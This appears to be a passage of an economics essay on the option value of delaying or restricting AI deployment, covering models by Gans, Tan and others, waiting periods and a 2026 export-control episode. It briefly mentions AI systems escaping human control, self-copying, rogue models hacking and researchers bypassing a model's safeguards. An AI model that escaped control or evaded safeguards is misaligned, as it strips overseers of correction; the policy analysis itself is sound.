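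### When harm appears only in use

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans 2024, published in *Economic Policy* in 2025) presents a two-period model. Its central assumption is that society can discover the harms of AI only by using it, and so learns nothing about them by waiting. Gans gives the example of generative AI in schools, which could make students less motivated or give them new ways to learn. A laboratory test can measure direct effects, but not how teachers and students will adapt.

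In each period, full adoption of AI brings a benefit B and, if AI is harmful, a larger damage d. AI is harmful with probability μ. Society chooses a level of adoption x between 0 and 1 in the first period, and if AI is harmful, society finds out before the second period with probability x. The discount factor for the second period is β.

Without learning, society should adopt if μ is below B/d. Suppose instead that it can learn by adopting and can reverse adoption completely. Full adoption then reveals the truth, and society continues only if AI is harmless, so adopting is worth

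B − μd + β(1 − μ)B.

This is positive if μ < (1 + β)B/(d + βB). (The 2024 draft has a minus sign in this denominator, but its algebra gives a plus.) If B is 1, d is 4 and β is 0.9, learning raises the limit from 25 percent to about 39 percent. At 35 percent, society expects to lose 0.4 in the first period and gain 0.585 in the second.

If adoption is irreversible, society cannot reduce it below x in the second period, even after discovering harm. The best interior level of first-period adoption is then

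x = ½ + (B − μd)/[2βμ(d − B)].

The table gives the best first-period adoption for the same numbers. In the columns for learning by waiting, which Gans calls "lab learning", research reveals the truth by the second period.

| Probability that AI is harmful | No learning | Learning by adopting, reversible | Learning by adopting, irreversible | Learning by waiting, reversible | Learning by waiting, irreversible |
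|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 20% | 100% | 100% | 69% | 100% | 0% |
| 28% | 0% | 100% | 42% | 0% | 0% |
| 35% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Learning by adopting most favours fast adoption when society can reverse its decision. When it cannot, an optimistic society should hold back somewhat, while a mildly pessimistic one should adopt some of a technology it would otherwise reject. Gans differs from Acemoglu and Lensman mostly in the 20 percent row, where, with the same irreversible technology and the same beliefs, society should adopt 69 percent if it learns from use and nothing if it learns from research.

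The draft overstates how pessimistic a society can be and still have reason to adopt irreversibly. In this example, its formula puts the limit at about 33 percent, but the correct limit is about 28.6 percent. At 30 percent, the interior formula gives adoption of about 38 percent, which loses 0.07 on average, while never adopting loses nothing.

### Harms that cannot be survived or contained

Learning by adopting is useful only if the first sign of harm is much smaller than the harm it warns of. In the reversible case, even full adoption of a harmful technology causes only one period of damage, after which everything returns to normal. If a disaster killed everyone, nobody could use what it revealed about the technology. The information is equally useless if full adoption cannot be undone, and the model then gives the same 25 percent limit as when society learns nothing.

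Gans considers ordinary harms, such as job losses, misinformation and threats to cybersecurity. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of the article, likewise presents the debate as being about non-existential risks. For such risks, the objection to a pause is strong, because a six-month pause would reveal little about how AI affects jobs unless someone used the time to study those effects. The objection doesn't extend to systems that might escape human control.

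The model also leaves out harm that takes time to appear no matter how many people use the technology. If chatbots cause a generation of students to learn less, universal adoption this year will not reveal it by next year. Rapid adoption would then expose everyone before most of the information about the harm was available.

Gans points out that policies to limit harm, such as investment in cybersecurity or support for displaced workers, make rapid adoption less useful as a source of information because there is less damage for that information to prevent.

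### Pilots and limited tests

In the opinion article *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans (2024) accepts that AI's consequences may be hard to reverse and recommends small-scale experiments instead of a pause. Yet in the formal model, small experiments are of little use because adoption by 5 percent of users has only a 5 percent chance of revealing harm.

Suppose a pilot with 5 percent of users had a 60 percent chance of revealing harm. In the irreversible example with a 30 percent probability of harm, the best choice was not to adopt. The pilot would be worth 0.27 on average in that example. Waiting for equally reliable laboratory research would be worth more, 0.31, because nobody would be exposed in the meantime. The pilot is therefore the better choice only when use reveals harms that research would miss.

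Any harm from the pilot also has to be containable. If a harmful system did the full damage of 4 in the second period even after a small release, for example by copying itself to other computers, the same pilot would lose 0.34 on average.

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) centres its model on limited tests. It assumes that the chance of an informative result rises quickly with the first few users and more slowly after that. For example, if the chance is proportional to the square root of the number of users and reaches 100 percent at 1 million, a test with 250,000 users has a 50 percent chance of being informative. In a population of 100 million, 250,000 users is the best test size if the discounted future gain per person from an informative test is 1 percent of the expected net harm per test user. If the gain is 2 percent of that harm, the best size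 is 1 million.

After the test, the regulator approves the system for everyone or orders its withdrawal. Guerreiro and colleagues show that this approach can work better than ordinary taxes when developers are more optimistic than the regulator and keep their beliefs private. A tax on actual damage will do little to deter a developer who thinks harm is unlikely. A tax on expected damage would have to be higher for more optimistic developers, who would then pretend to be pessimistic. A limit on the number of users avoids both problems, because it binds developers whatever they believe.

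For a release that cannot be reversed, the paper returns to the net present value rule. But it does so by giving the second period no weight, which makes the choice now-or-never and removes the option of testing first and deciding later. A developer may be able to end a test with a few thousand users even when nobody could recall a general release, and testing is most valuable in that case.

Guerreiro and colleagues cite Project Glasswing as a real-world example of the kind of test they describe. Under the project, Anthropic gave only restricted access to its Claude Mythos model in April 2026.

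A business considering AI faces a similar choice without the public harms. In *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026), a firm can deploy a system now, run a pilot or wait. Deployment involves a sunk cost and ties the firm to a system that captures only part of later improvements in AI. A pilot costs less, and the firm learns how to use AI from it, which makes a later deployment worth more. Piloting is better than waiting if it raises the expected value of the later decision by more than the pilot costs.

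In one of Tewari's examples, AI is expected to become 1.8 times as capable, and the installed system would capture 20 percent of the improvement. Deploying at once is worth −0.098, waiting is worth 0.014, and running a pilot is worth 0.117 after subtracting its cost of 0.12. The pilot would be worth running at any cost up to about 0.22. If the installed system could capture at least 48 percent of the improvement, the firm should deploy at once.

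If AI is instead expected to become 2.4 times as capable, deployment at the 20 percent capture rate is worth 0.016 and the pilot 0.726. Faster progress again favours delaying full commitment, but here the reason is that today's system will become outdated, not that it may do more damage. Tewari, who works at a firm that invests in AI, presents the numbers as illustrations, not estimates. The model also assumes that the amount the firm will learn is known in advance. The firm learns how to use AI profitably, so a successful pilot may reveal nothing about harm to anyone outside the firm.

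### Speed limits and safety research

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) studies a technology that a firm can scale up but never scale back, when the regulator may learn from both use and the passage of time and may know less than the firm. It recommends an adaptive speed limit, which caps the technology's scale in each period based on what the regulator has learned so far. The cap is the scale the regulator would choose if it controlled the technology directly.

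This policy gives the best worst-case guarantee, whatever extra information the firm has and however much more willing it is to take risks. The cap limits a firm that wants to go faster. If a firm with more information and more willingness to take risks still chooses to stay below the cap, its caution also benefits society on average. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover a firm that holds back for other reasons, such as weak demand or a wish to keep prices high. Koh and Sanguanmoo also leave open where the cap should be, since that depends on the regulator's estimates of benefit and harm.

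In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the passage of time without a disaster is enough to make the technology seem safer. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, instead assumes that delay makes AI safer only if researchers use the time to develop protection. In Gan's model, existing AI systems carry some risk every month they operate, and each advance to a stronger system adds more. A pause without safety research postpones the risk from stronger systems but prolongs exposure to the risk from existing ones.

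Gan's example uses judgments from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the example, AI developed at full speed takes 18 months to go from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at almost every mental task, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A regulator wants to limit the monthly risk to about 1 percent and the delay to 12 months, because a rival might catch up. Safety research would have to cut the risk of the final model by a factor of about 57. Even if a laboratory used all its computing power for this research, it would need at least 17 months at the assumed productivity. With the maximum delay, 30 months are available, so the regulator cannot meet both limits if productivity is below 57 percent of the assumed level.

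Gan proposes that the laboratory first put all its computing power into safety research and then follow its original development path. The laboratory's computing power doubles every six months, so after a year's delay it can keep the original pace with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and can use much of the rest for more safety research. Under this plan, the laboratory can keep both promises if productivity is at least about 69 percent of the assumed level. At that minimum, the chance of catastrophe falls to 8 percent, and customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years of AI services. But nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe, so a regulator could not yet know whether a 12-month delay would be enough.

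## What changes when AI deployment and AI delay are both partly irreversible

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, some users can never give up a harmful AI system, while the only loss from a delay is the benefits AI would have brought during those years. In practice, a delay can also do lasting harm, which weakens the case for caution but does not eliminate it.

### What deployment can make permanent

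The plainest example of irreversible deployment is publishing a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone needs to run the model. Once people have downloaded them, the developer cannot recall the copies or restore safeguards that users have removed. Michael Aaron Cody (2026), in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*, points out that a trained model is a file that people can send in seconds, whereas chips are heavy and come from a few manufacturers. Cody compares models with encryption software, which American officials classed as a munition in the 1990s. By 1996 it was clear that nobody could contain published mathematics, and the government moved most commercial encryption to a different set of controls.

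Model weights are like encryption software in how they can be copied, but less like it in how they can be used. An encryption program runs on any laptop, while the largest models need many expensive chips, so a government that controls chips keeps some influence over the use of a model whose weights are public.

A developer can withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers, unless someone steals the weights. Theft has much the same effect as publishing the weights, and it can happen before any release. According to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic postponed training its next model partly to protect the weights better.

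Withdrawal also does not undo harm that has already occurred. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that attackers it believed were backed by a Chinese state body had used its coding agent against about 30 companies and public bodies. Closing such accounts does not reverse an intrusion that has already succeeded.

Dependence is harder to document. An organisation that hands work to AI may lose the staff and skills needed to take it back, like the schools in Acemoglu and Lensman's example. When the American government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026, security teams lost a tool they used to find software flaws. But the interruption lasted less than three weeks and other models were available, so it is poor evidence of what would happen after ten years of reliance.

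Losing control of AI would be the most complete form of irreversibility, because people could no longer correct the mistake. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), lists it among the main risks of AI in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, along with cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption. The main worry is recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better successors with less and less human involvement. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* refers to numerous recently disclosed incidents of rogue models hacking. These incidents make the worry more credible, but they do not show how often control would be lost permanently.

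### What delay can make permanent

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. The patient can wait for a better surgeon but may die in the meantime. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom expects that an AI far more capable than humans could prevent most of these deaths. Dario Amodei mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

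The figure of 170,000 is an upper limit on the number of lives lost to a day's delay, and for most AI systems the true number must be far lower. A delay leads to deaths only if the system would have prevented them and nobody makes up the lost time.

The evidence from older technologies, including the estimates for Golden Rice, is firmer. Winter and Bullock (2026) write in *Radical Optionality* that hundreds of thousands of people have probably died early from air pollution because regulation made nuclear power so expensive. That estimate also depends on how many reactors utilities would have built under lighter rules.

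A long ban would also strand investment. Chips lose value as better ones appear, research teams disperse, and companies that have rebuilt their operations around AI can't recover what they spent. There is little evidence on how large these losses would be. Much of the hardware could do other work, and a pause of a few weeks would strand very little.

Finally, a restriction can outlast the reason for it. Winter and Bullock argue that regulatory regimes are "stickier and more path-dependent than you might expect". They also point out that the personal computer made a 1992 American law on home audio recording mostly obsolete almost as soon as it passed. But not every restriction lasts. Besides the change in encryption policy, Cody describes how the Commerce Department withdrew a proposed rule on intrusion software after security researchers objected that it would also cover legitimate testing.

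### Which act counts as the investment

In Pindyck's model the irreversible investment is the policy, so the option value favours waiting to regulate. In the valley example the irreversible investment is the development, so the option value favours leaving the valley alone. An analyst of AI can treat either deployment or regulation as the investment. Uncertainty is a reason to hold AI back if the investment is deployment, but a reason to let deployment continue if it is regulation.

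Will Rinehart makes the second choice in *The Value of Waiting* (2025). He argues that regulators hold a real option, because they can act now or keep their authority in reserve until they know more. The benefits of a new regulation should therefore outweigh the loss of that flexibility as well as its direct costs.

The algebra is correct whether deployment or restriction is treated as the irreversible investment. But companies deploy while a regulator waits, and some restriction is usually in force while companies wait. Anyone who counts the option value of only one kind of waiting has therefore largely determined the answer by choosing which action to call the investment.

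Deployment and delay should each be judged by how much they commit society. Publishing a model's weights commits society permanently, as does a ban that nobody can lift. A trial with a few thousand users, or a restriction that actually ends after two months, commits it only briefly. This applies Pindyck's contrast between committing to a path and committing for a moment to both deployment and delay. It supports waiting before either an irreversible release or a lasting ban.

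Waiting has this advantage only under certain conditions. Tewari cites Adner and Levinthal's 2004 argument that a sequence of decisions is a real option only if there is a credible right to act later, a limit to the possible loss and a real decision still to come. Waiting to regulate fails these tests if the government will lack the power to act once it sees the harm, or if the harm in the meantime could be unlimited. Waiting to deploy fails them if nobody will be able to lift the restriction.

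### A worked example

The following numbers are purely illustrative and come from no study. Suppose that deploying an AI system brings a gain of 100 if it is safe, which has a probability of 90 percent, and a loss of 400 if it is not. Deploying now is then worth

0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 400 = 50.

A delay costs 5 in losses that nobody can make good later, and it multiplies the value of whatever follows by 0.95. With probability 0.6 the delay reveals whether the system is safe, and an unsafe system is then never deployed. If the delay reveals nothing, deployment goes ahead anyway. Delaying is worth

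−5 + 0.95 × [0.6 × 0.9 × 100 + 0.4 × 50] = 65.3.

Delay is therefore better by 15.3. In Traeger's terms, this difference is the real-option value. It equals the quasi-option value of 22.8, which is the gain from learning, minus the 7.5 that delay would lose if nothing were learned.

Suppose the restriction might become permanent, in which case society loses the 5 and never gets the benefits. Delay is still better as long as the probability of permanence is below about 22 percent. If the restriction is sure to end, delay is better as long as the chance of learning the truth is above about 20 percent.

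| Assumptions | Deploy now | Delay | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic case | 50 | 65.3 | Delay |
| 10% chance that the delay becomes permanent | 50 | 58.3 | Delay |
| 30% chance that the delay becomes permanent | 50 | 44.2 | Deploy now |
| 10% chance of learning the truth | 50 | 46.3 | Deploy now |
| Half the harm can be undone | 70 | 72.9 | Delay |
| Half the harm can be undone, 10% chance of a permanent delay | 70 | 65.1 | Deploy now |

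Partial reversal makes deployment more attractive here, just as it made early adoption more attractive in Pindyck's two-date model. If society can undo half the harm, the advantage of delay shrinks to 2.9, and a 4 percent chance that the restriction becomes permanent is enough to remove it. If society can undo more than about 62 percent of the harm, it should deploy at once, even if the restriction is certain to end.

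The same numbers also provide an argument against a hasty ban. Suppose the chance that the system is safe is only 70 percent. Deploying now would lose 50 on average, while a permanent ban is worth 0, so a regulator who had to choose between them today would choose the ban under the net present value rule. But a temporary restriction, after which society deploys the system only if it has proved safe, is worth 34.9, and a regulator who imposed the permanent ban now would give up that value.

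With the other numbers unchanged, temporary restriction is the best of the three choices whenever the chance of safety is between about 9 and 96 percent. The range is so wide because the example assumes that the restriction causes little loss, is likely to produce new information and is certain to end. The last assumption matters most to people who are optimistic about the technology. At a 90 percent chance of safety, a 22 percent chance that the restriction becomes permanent makes delay a mistake. At a 70 percent chance of safety, the restriction is better than an outright ban until the chance that it becomes permanent reaches about 87 percent.

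### Waiting to regulate and preparing to regulate

Rinehart's argument is strong when waiting does limited harm. A state that passes a poor law on hiring software may keep it for years, but if it waits, courts and regulators can still deal with many of the harms the software causes. Rinehart counts more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents that relate to AI, in addition to consumer protection law and the power to recall products.

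Some critics say the risks are too high to wait. Rinehart replies that such tools already exist, that speculative risks are a matter for federal, not state, law, and that for existential risks "detection is more important than prevention". The last point holds only if someone can still act on what they detect, so detecting a loss of control after it has become permanent would not help. Regulators can recall a faulty product, and a company can switch off a hosted model, but neither can recall published weights.

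Gibson and Tang, at Harvard Kennedy School, also treat AI regulation as an investment that a government can delay, expand, revise or abandon. But because the harm might be close to existential, they conclude that policymakers should err on the side of caution and revisit their decisions as evidence arrives. Their approach is more balanced than Rinehart's, provided that governments do revisit those decisions.

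Winter and Bullock propose that governments avoid heavy regulation for now and build their ability to regulate well later. They reject the assumption that greater safety must mean slower progress. Their proposed measures include reporting requirements for developers of the most advanced models, protection for whistleblowers, government testing before release, better security for model weights, and legal definitions that officials can update faster than a statute. Since recruiting experts and setting up secure tests take years, a government that starts only when the danger is obvious will probably be too late.

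In the worked example, this strategy raises the chance of learning whether an AI system is safe. A government with little ability to test AI might have only a 20 percent chance of finding out, and delay would then be no better than immediate deployment. Raising that chance to 60 percent gives delay its entire advantage of 15.3 over immediate deployment. Flexible definitions address the other threshold, because they make it easier to lift a restriction when the reason for it no longer applies.

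Capacity alone does not keep options open, however, because deployment continues while the government prepares. Winter and Bullock's strategy therefore works best for systems that can still be withdrawn. If developers publish the weights of a dangerous model before the testers are ready, the tests will come too late for anyone to withdraw it. So securing weights is probably the most urgent item on their list, yet they propose only voluntary standards for it.

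They also go too far in setting almost no limit on the money, effort and political capital governments should put into this work. They argue that a measure with a 95 percent chance of being useless would still be worth taking, given what is at stake. That may be right for money. But political capital is scarcer, and a government that uses it on measures with little chance of success may have none left when it needs to impose or lift a restriction.

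### Waiting periods of 14 to 90 days

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, but argues for going slowly enough to manage the risks. He proposes that American law require a company that trains a significantly more capable model to wait before using it to improve later models. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified agency could lengthen it substantially (quoted in Häggström 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the company has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and will extend that delay if its safety work is not far enough along by January.

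Even a small chance of learning whether the system is safe can justify a short wait of this kind. If the delay in the worked example lasts a year and its losses are proportional to time, a 14-day wait needs only a 0.7 percent chance of revealing whether the system is safe, a 60-day wait about 3 percent and a 90-day wait about 5 percent. But a short wait also gains little, so a small risk of its becoming permanent can outweigh the benefit. If a 60-day wait had a 10 percent chance of revealing whether the system is safe, a 5 percent chance of its becoming permanent would cancel the gain. The agency's power to lengthen the wait is useful when tests are worrying or inconclusive, but it could also turn a short wait into a long one.

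Critics object that the waits are too short to matter. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Eli Lifland, 2026) reports the AI Futures Project's modelling of their effect. If every improvement from January 2027 had to wait 60 to 90 days, AI that can fully automate AI research would arrive about 2 months later, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work about 3.5 to 5 months later. These are medians of very wide ranges. A 14-day wait would delay the two by about 2 and 4 weeks respectively.

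In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the group's model to estimate that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, by 126 days, and a 14-day wait would postpone it by 37. The effect is small because researchers can continue with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. They contrast this with Amodei's own argument in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

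Häggström made a simpler calculation. If six more generations of models remain before the point of no return, and nothing happens during each 14-day wait, the waits add up to 84 days. Häggström thinks a company that might destroy the world should take any chance to delay that outcome, whatever its competitors do.

The estimates come from informal models, two of them closely related, but all suggest that these waits would gain months at most. Whether that is enough depends on how people use the time. A wait yields no information about the new model if nobody tests it, so Amodei's other proposals, mandatory testing and independent evaluators inside the companies, matter more to the wait's option value than its exact length. People can also use the time to strengthen protections. Amodei says the training delay helped Anthropic move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security issues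 in its internal systems.

The timing of a pause matters as well as its length. In Gan's scenario, which has a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, a one-month pause at the start with the usual share of safety research lowers that chance to about 72 percent. If the laboratory moves its research computing to safety work during that month, the chance falls to about 68 percent. Pausing later helps less, because the existing model has become more dangerous and there are fewer advances left that new knowledge could make safer. After about 16 months, a further pause does more harm than good.

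Bostrom favours the opposite order for many settings, moving quickly to advanced capability and then pausing briefly before full deployment. Gan acknowledges that this can be better if stronger models make safety research much more productive. Nobody yet knows how much they do, and a laboratory that delays its pause gives up the early months that are worth most in Gan's scenario.

### A restriction that was lifted

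On June 12, 2026, the American government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released three days earlier. The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get around Fable 5's safeguards and make it identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company suspended both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality. The government lifted the controls on June 30 (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*), and Fable 5 was back in general use the next day.

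The delay did produce new information. Anthropic tested other models and found that several less capable ones could identify the same vulnerabilities, so the technique had not exposed any unusual ability. It also trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99 percent of cases. But these are the company's own findings, and it could have run the same tests with the models still available. Cody argues that the order did little for national security because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 offered the same broad capabilities throughout.

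The government lifted the order quickly but kept the power to impose other restrictions, and some of the order's effects outlasted it. The new filter blocks more harmless requests during routine programming, and Anthropic promised to give the government expanded early access to its most capable models. The Center for American Progress argues that the order also turned a voluntary framework for releasing models into a licensing system in practice. On June 26, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, and in July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. In October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that the administration had still not published the framework.

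A single case can't show how often restrictions on AI become permanent. If half of them did, the first one would still have an even chance of being lifted, and a 50 percent chance of permanence is more than twice the limit in the worked example. The June order was also unusually easy to reverse. It affected one company, which worked closely with the government to end it, and it required no vote in Congress. A statute or an international treaty would be harder to undo, and the mixed evidence from encryption and nuclear power is more relevant to those.

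### Unknown probabilities and unlimited losses

Nobody knows the probability that an advanced AI system is safe, or the chances that a delay will reveal whether it is safe or become permanent. Gibson and Tang suggest break-even analysis for such cases, in which the analyst calculates how large an unknown number would have to be to change the decision, instead of estimating it. The thresholds of 20 and 22 percent above are examples. They narrow the disagreement, since two people who differ about whether a system is 70 or 90 percent likely to be safe may both support a short restriction. But each threshold assumes that all the other numbers are right, so it is much less useful to someone who doubts several of them at once.

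A larger possible loss makes the rule for ending a delay more important. Suppose an unsafe system would cause a loss of 4,000 instead of 400. Deploying now is then worth −310. A delay that expires automatically, with deployment going ahead if nobody has learned anything, is worth −71.5. A delay after which society deploys the system only if it has proved safe is worth 46.3. For very dangerous systems, a waiting period that can be extended is therefore much better than a fixed one, even if it might become permanent.

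Reliable tests also become essential. If the tests pass one unsafe system in a hundred, never deploying becomes better than the extendable delay once the possible loss reaches about 81,000.

Some writers apply the precautionary argument about infinite losses to human extinction. Winter and Bullock call the argument theoretically sound but doubt that it favours restriction. AI might prevent a nuclear war or pandemic that would otherwise end civilisation, so delay could also lead to an infinite loss. This reply, like van den Belt's similar one, does not address arguments based on large but finite losses.

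### Whose losses count

Bostrom considers only people who are alive now. In his simplest model, they can expect another 40 years of life without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it, because medicine would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. Launching superintelligence immediately raises average life expectancy as long as the risk that it kills everyone is below about 97 percent. That limit depends almost entirely on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent.

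When launch can wait for safer methods, the best date depends on how fast the risk falls. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before launch, m₁ the rate after it, and k the rate at which the risk declines. Life expectancy is then highest if launch takes place when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + k).

With an initial risk of 20 percent and Bostrom's life expectancies, it is best to launch at once if the risk halves every 14 years, wait less than three months if it halves every 7 years, and wait 3.2 years if it halves every 2 years. If it halves every three months, the best wait is only 1.1 years, because little risk is left by then. Bostrom likewise finds that very slow and very fast progress both favour an earlier launch than progress in between.

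Even from this viewpoint, a small reduction in risk can justify a short delay. Suppose superintelligence would end all deaths on the day it arrived. A 126-day delay would then result in about 21 million additional deaths, or 0.26 percent of the world's population. If every living person counts equally, the delay would be worthwhile as long as it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than 0.26 percentage points.

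People who also count future generations should accept far longer delays, because extinction would prevent all of those lives, while a late start would prevent only a small share of them. Bostrom showed in 2003 that even very long delays can be best on this view if they reduce the risk of extinction, but he leaves this view out of his 2026 calculations. Giving extra weight to the worst off among the living instead favours an earlier launch.

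The living also have conflicting interests. If superintelligence added 20 years to everyone's life, a person with 5 years left would gain from an immediate launch at any risk below 80 percent, but a person with 60 years left would gain only if the risk were below 25 percent. Better safety tests could measure that risk, but they could not determine how a government should weigh one person's years against the other's. Waiting for more information about AI therefore has no option value on that question.

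## How rivalry erodes the value of waiting

In nearly all the models so far, one decision-maker owns the option to wait and gives it up only by acting. A company or country whose rivals hold the same option can also lose it if one of them acts first.

### When the first to invest takes the prize

In Traeger's example of a project that costs 1 and pays 4 or 0 with equal odds, investing at once was worth 1 and waiting for news was worth 1.35 at a discount factor of 0.9. Suppose two firms want the project and only the first to invest gets it. If they invest at the same time, each has an even chance of getting it. The table adds a weaker project that pays 2.2 or 0, with the same cost and odds. Without a rival, investing in it at once is worth 0.1 and waiting is worth 0.54.

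| What the firms do | Project pays 4 or 0 | Project pays 2.2 or 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Both invest now | 0.5 each | 0.05 each |
| One invests now, the other waits | 1 for the investor, 0 for the other | 0.1 for the investor, 0 for the other |
| Both wait for the news | 0.675 each | 0.27 each |

The first project creates a prisoner's dilemma, in which each firm does better by investing now whatever the other does. Both therefore invest, and together they expect 1 instead of 1.35, losing the entire real-option value of 0.35. The second project creates a trust dilemma, in which a firm should wait if it expects its competitor to wait and invest if it expects its competitor to invest.

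When firms can move at any time, the fear of coming second can bring investment forward. In a 1985 model by Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole, the cost of adopting a technology falls over time, which gives firms a reason to wait. But if one firm plans to adopt on a certain date, the other gains by adopting just before it, so the first has to move earlier still. The adoption date keeps moving earlier until leading is worth no more than following. *Preemptive Investment under Uncertainty* (Steg 2015) extends the analysis to uncertain profits. Firms with a first-mover advantage race to invest unless waiting leads to a later outcome worth at least as much to them. Some models have equilibria in which the firms avoid the race and may both be better off.

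Weeds (2002), in *Real Options and Game Theory*, calculates how much option value remains in a patent race where investing costs 100 and the value of the patent has a volatility of 25 percent a year. When the net present value is zero, the opportunities to invest are worth 40 to a single firm that holds them all, but 12 in total to two competitors. If research succeeds faster, which makes a head start more valuable, the competitors' total falls from 12 to 5 and then to 1. But if volatility rises to 35 percent, both competitors delay, and the opportunities are worth 47 to them, compared with 51 to a single firm.

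Firms can delay in this patent race because a head start doesn't last. Once one firm begins its research, the other begins too, to avoid losing the patent, and both then have an equal chance of winning it. Weeds compares them to distance runners who stay in a pack until near the finish. Firms are more likely to rush to invest first if the leader keeps its advantage after the follower invests. Competition can even lengthen the wait when the second firm can learn from the first. If societies learn about AI's harms only by using it, as Gans assumes, each country has some reason to let another go first.

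### News that leaves both players worse off

In the valley example, quasi-option value is never negative because a single planner can always ignore new information. In *Quasi-option value under strategic interactions*, Fujii and Ishikawa (2012) study two players who each decide whether to make an irreversible investment. They find that quasi-option value is a problematic concept in this setting and that, under some conditions, the prospect of information makes the outcome less efficient.

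A simple example, which is not theirs, shows how this can happen. Two countries each own half of an uncleared forest. Clearing a half is worth 6 to its owner. Each preserved half is worth either 5 or 9 to each country, with equal odds. If the countries don't learn which value is correct, each preserves its half, because the average of 7 is more than 6, and each expects 14 on average from the two halves together.

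Now suppose both countries learn the true value before deciding. If it is 9, both preserve and each receives 18. If it is 5, each clears its own half, because clearing brings it 6 and preserving only 5. Each ends up with 6, although each would have received 10 if both had preserved. The average is 12, so by Traeger's definition the quasi-option value is 12 − 14, or −2. A country cannot avoid this loss by ignoring the news, because its neighbour can still act on it.

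Fujii and Ishikawa suggest sending the players a noisy signal or telling them different things. In the forest example, a study that could only move even odds to 70–30 would leave the expected value of a half at 6.2 or more, so both countries would keep preserving. Telling only one country the truth would raise the average payoff from 12 to 13. Either remedy needs a regulator who controls what the players know, which is hard to imagine between rival governments.

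In the standard model with one decision-maker, real-option value equals the expected value of information. Fujii and Ishikawa (2013), in *Arrow–Fisher–Hanemann–Henry and Dixit–Pindyck Option Values Under Strategic Interactions*, add that this equality no longer holds when decision-makers interact strategically.

### Tan's race to artificial general intelligence

In these models a firm that loses the race loses only its opportunity. Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, considers a race in which the winner's mistake could ruin everyone. Two countries compete to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all human cognitive work. The system has a value V, which moves at random like the harm per ton in Pindyck's model, and deploying it costs I. With probability π it is safe. Otherwise it causes a catastrophe that costs each country D. If S is the share of the value that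 goes to the country that comes second, the payoffs are

leader = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower = SπV − (1 − π)D.

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines. Setting the payoffs equal therefore removes it, and a country prefers leading to following once V exceeds

I/[(1 − 2S)π].

A country that looked only at whether its own expected payoff was positive would wait until V reached

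[I + (1 − π)D]/[(1 − S)π].

Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the suicide region. Countries in this range deploy even though they expect to lose by doing so, because they expect to lose more if the other country deploys first. The table shows this with illustrative numbers that are not Tan's: a value of 100, a deployment cost of 10, an 80 percent chance of safety, and no payoff for the follower.

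| Loss to each country in a catastrophe | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff | Leading beats following when V exceeds | Leader breaks even when V reaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | −20 | 12.5 | 37.5 |
| 1,000 | −130 | −200 | 12.5 | 262.5 |
| 10,000 | −1,930 | −2,000 | 12.5 | 2,512.5 |

Leading is better than following by 70 in every row. Tan concludes that a "warning shot", a limited disaster that convinces both countries that D is larger than they thought, would not slow the race unless it also led them to change the payoffs.

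### Liability and a shared prize

Imposing a private liability on whoever deploys an unsafe system would change the payoffs. The follower does not bear this liability, so it does not cancel out when the payoffs from leading and following are compared. The December 2025 version of the paper gives a formula for the necessary amount, but the formula gives zero when the winner takes everything. That cannot be right, because the suicide region exists when there is no liability. By Tan's own thresholds, the liability in the winner-take-all case should be D. A later draft instead uses the threshold of a planner who counts both countries' losses, which gives a liability of 2D.

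With D at 1,000, a liability of 2,000 raises the countries' deployment threshold to 512.5, the value of V at which the planner breaks even. This restores the net present value rule but not the value of waiting. With the hurdle multiple of 2 from Pindyck's base case, the planner should wait until V reaches 1,025, and raising the countries' threshold to that level would require a liability of about 4,050.

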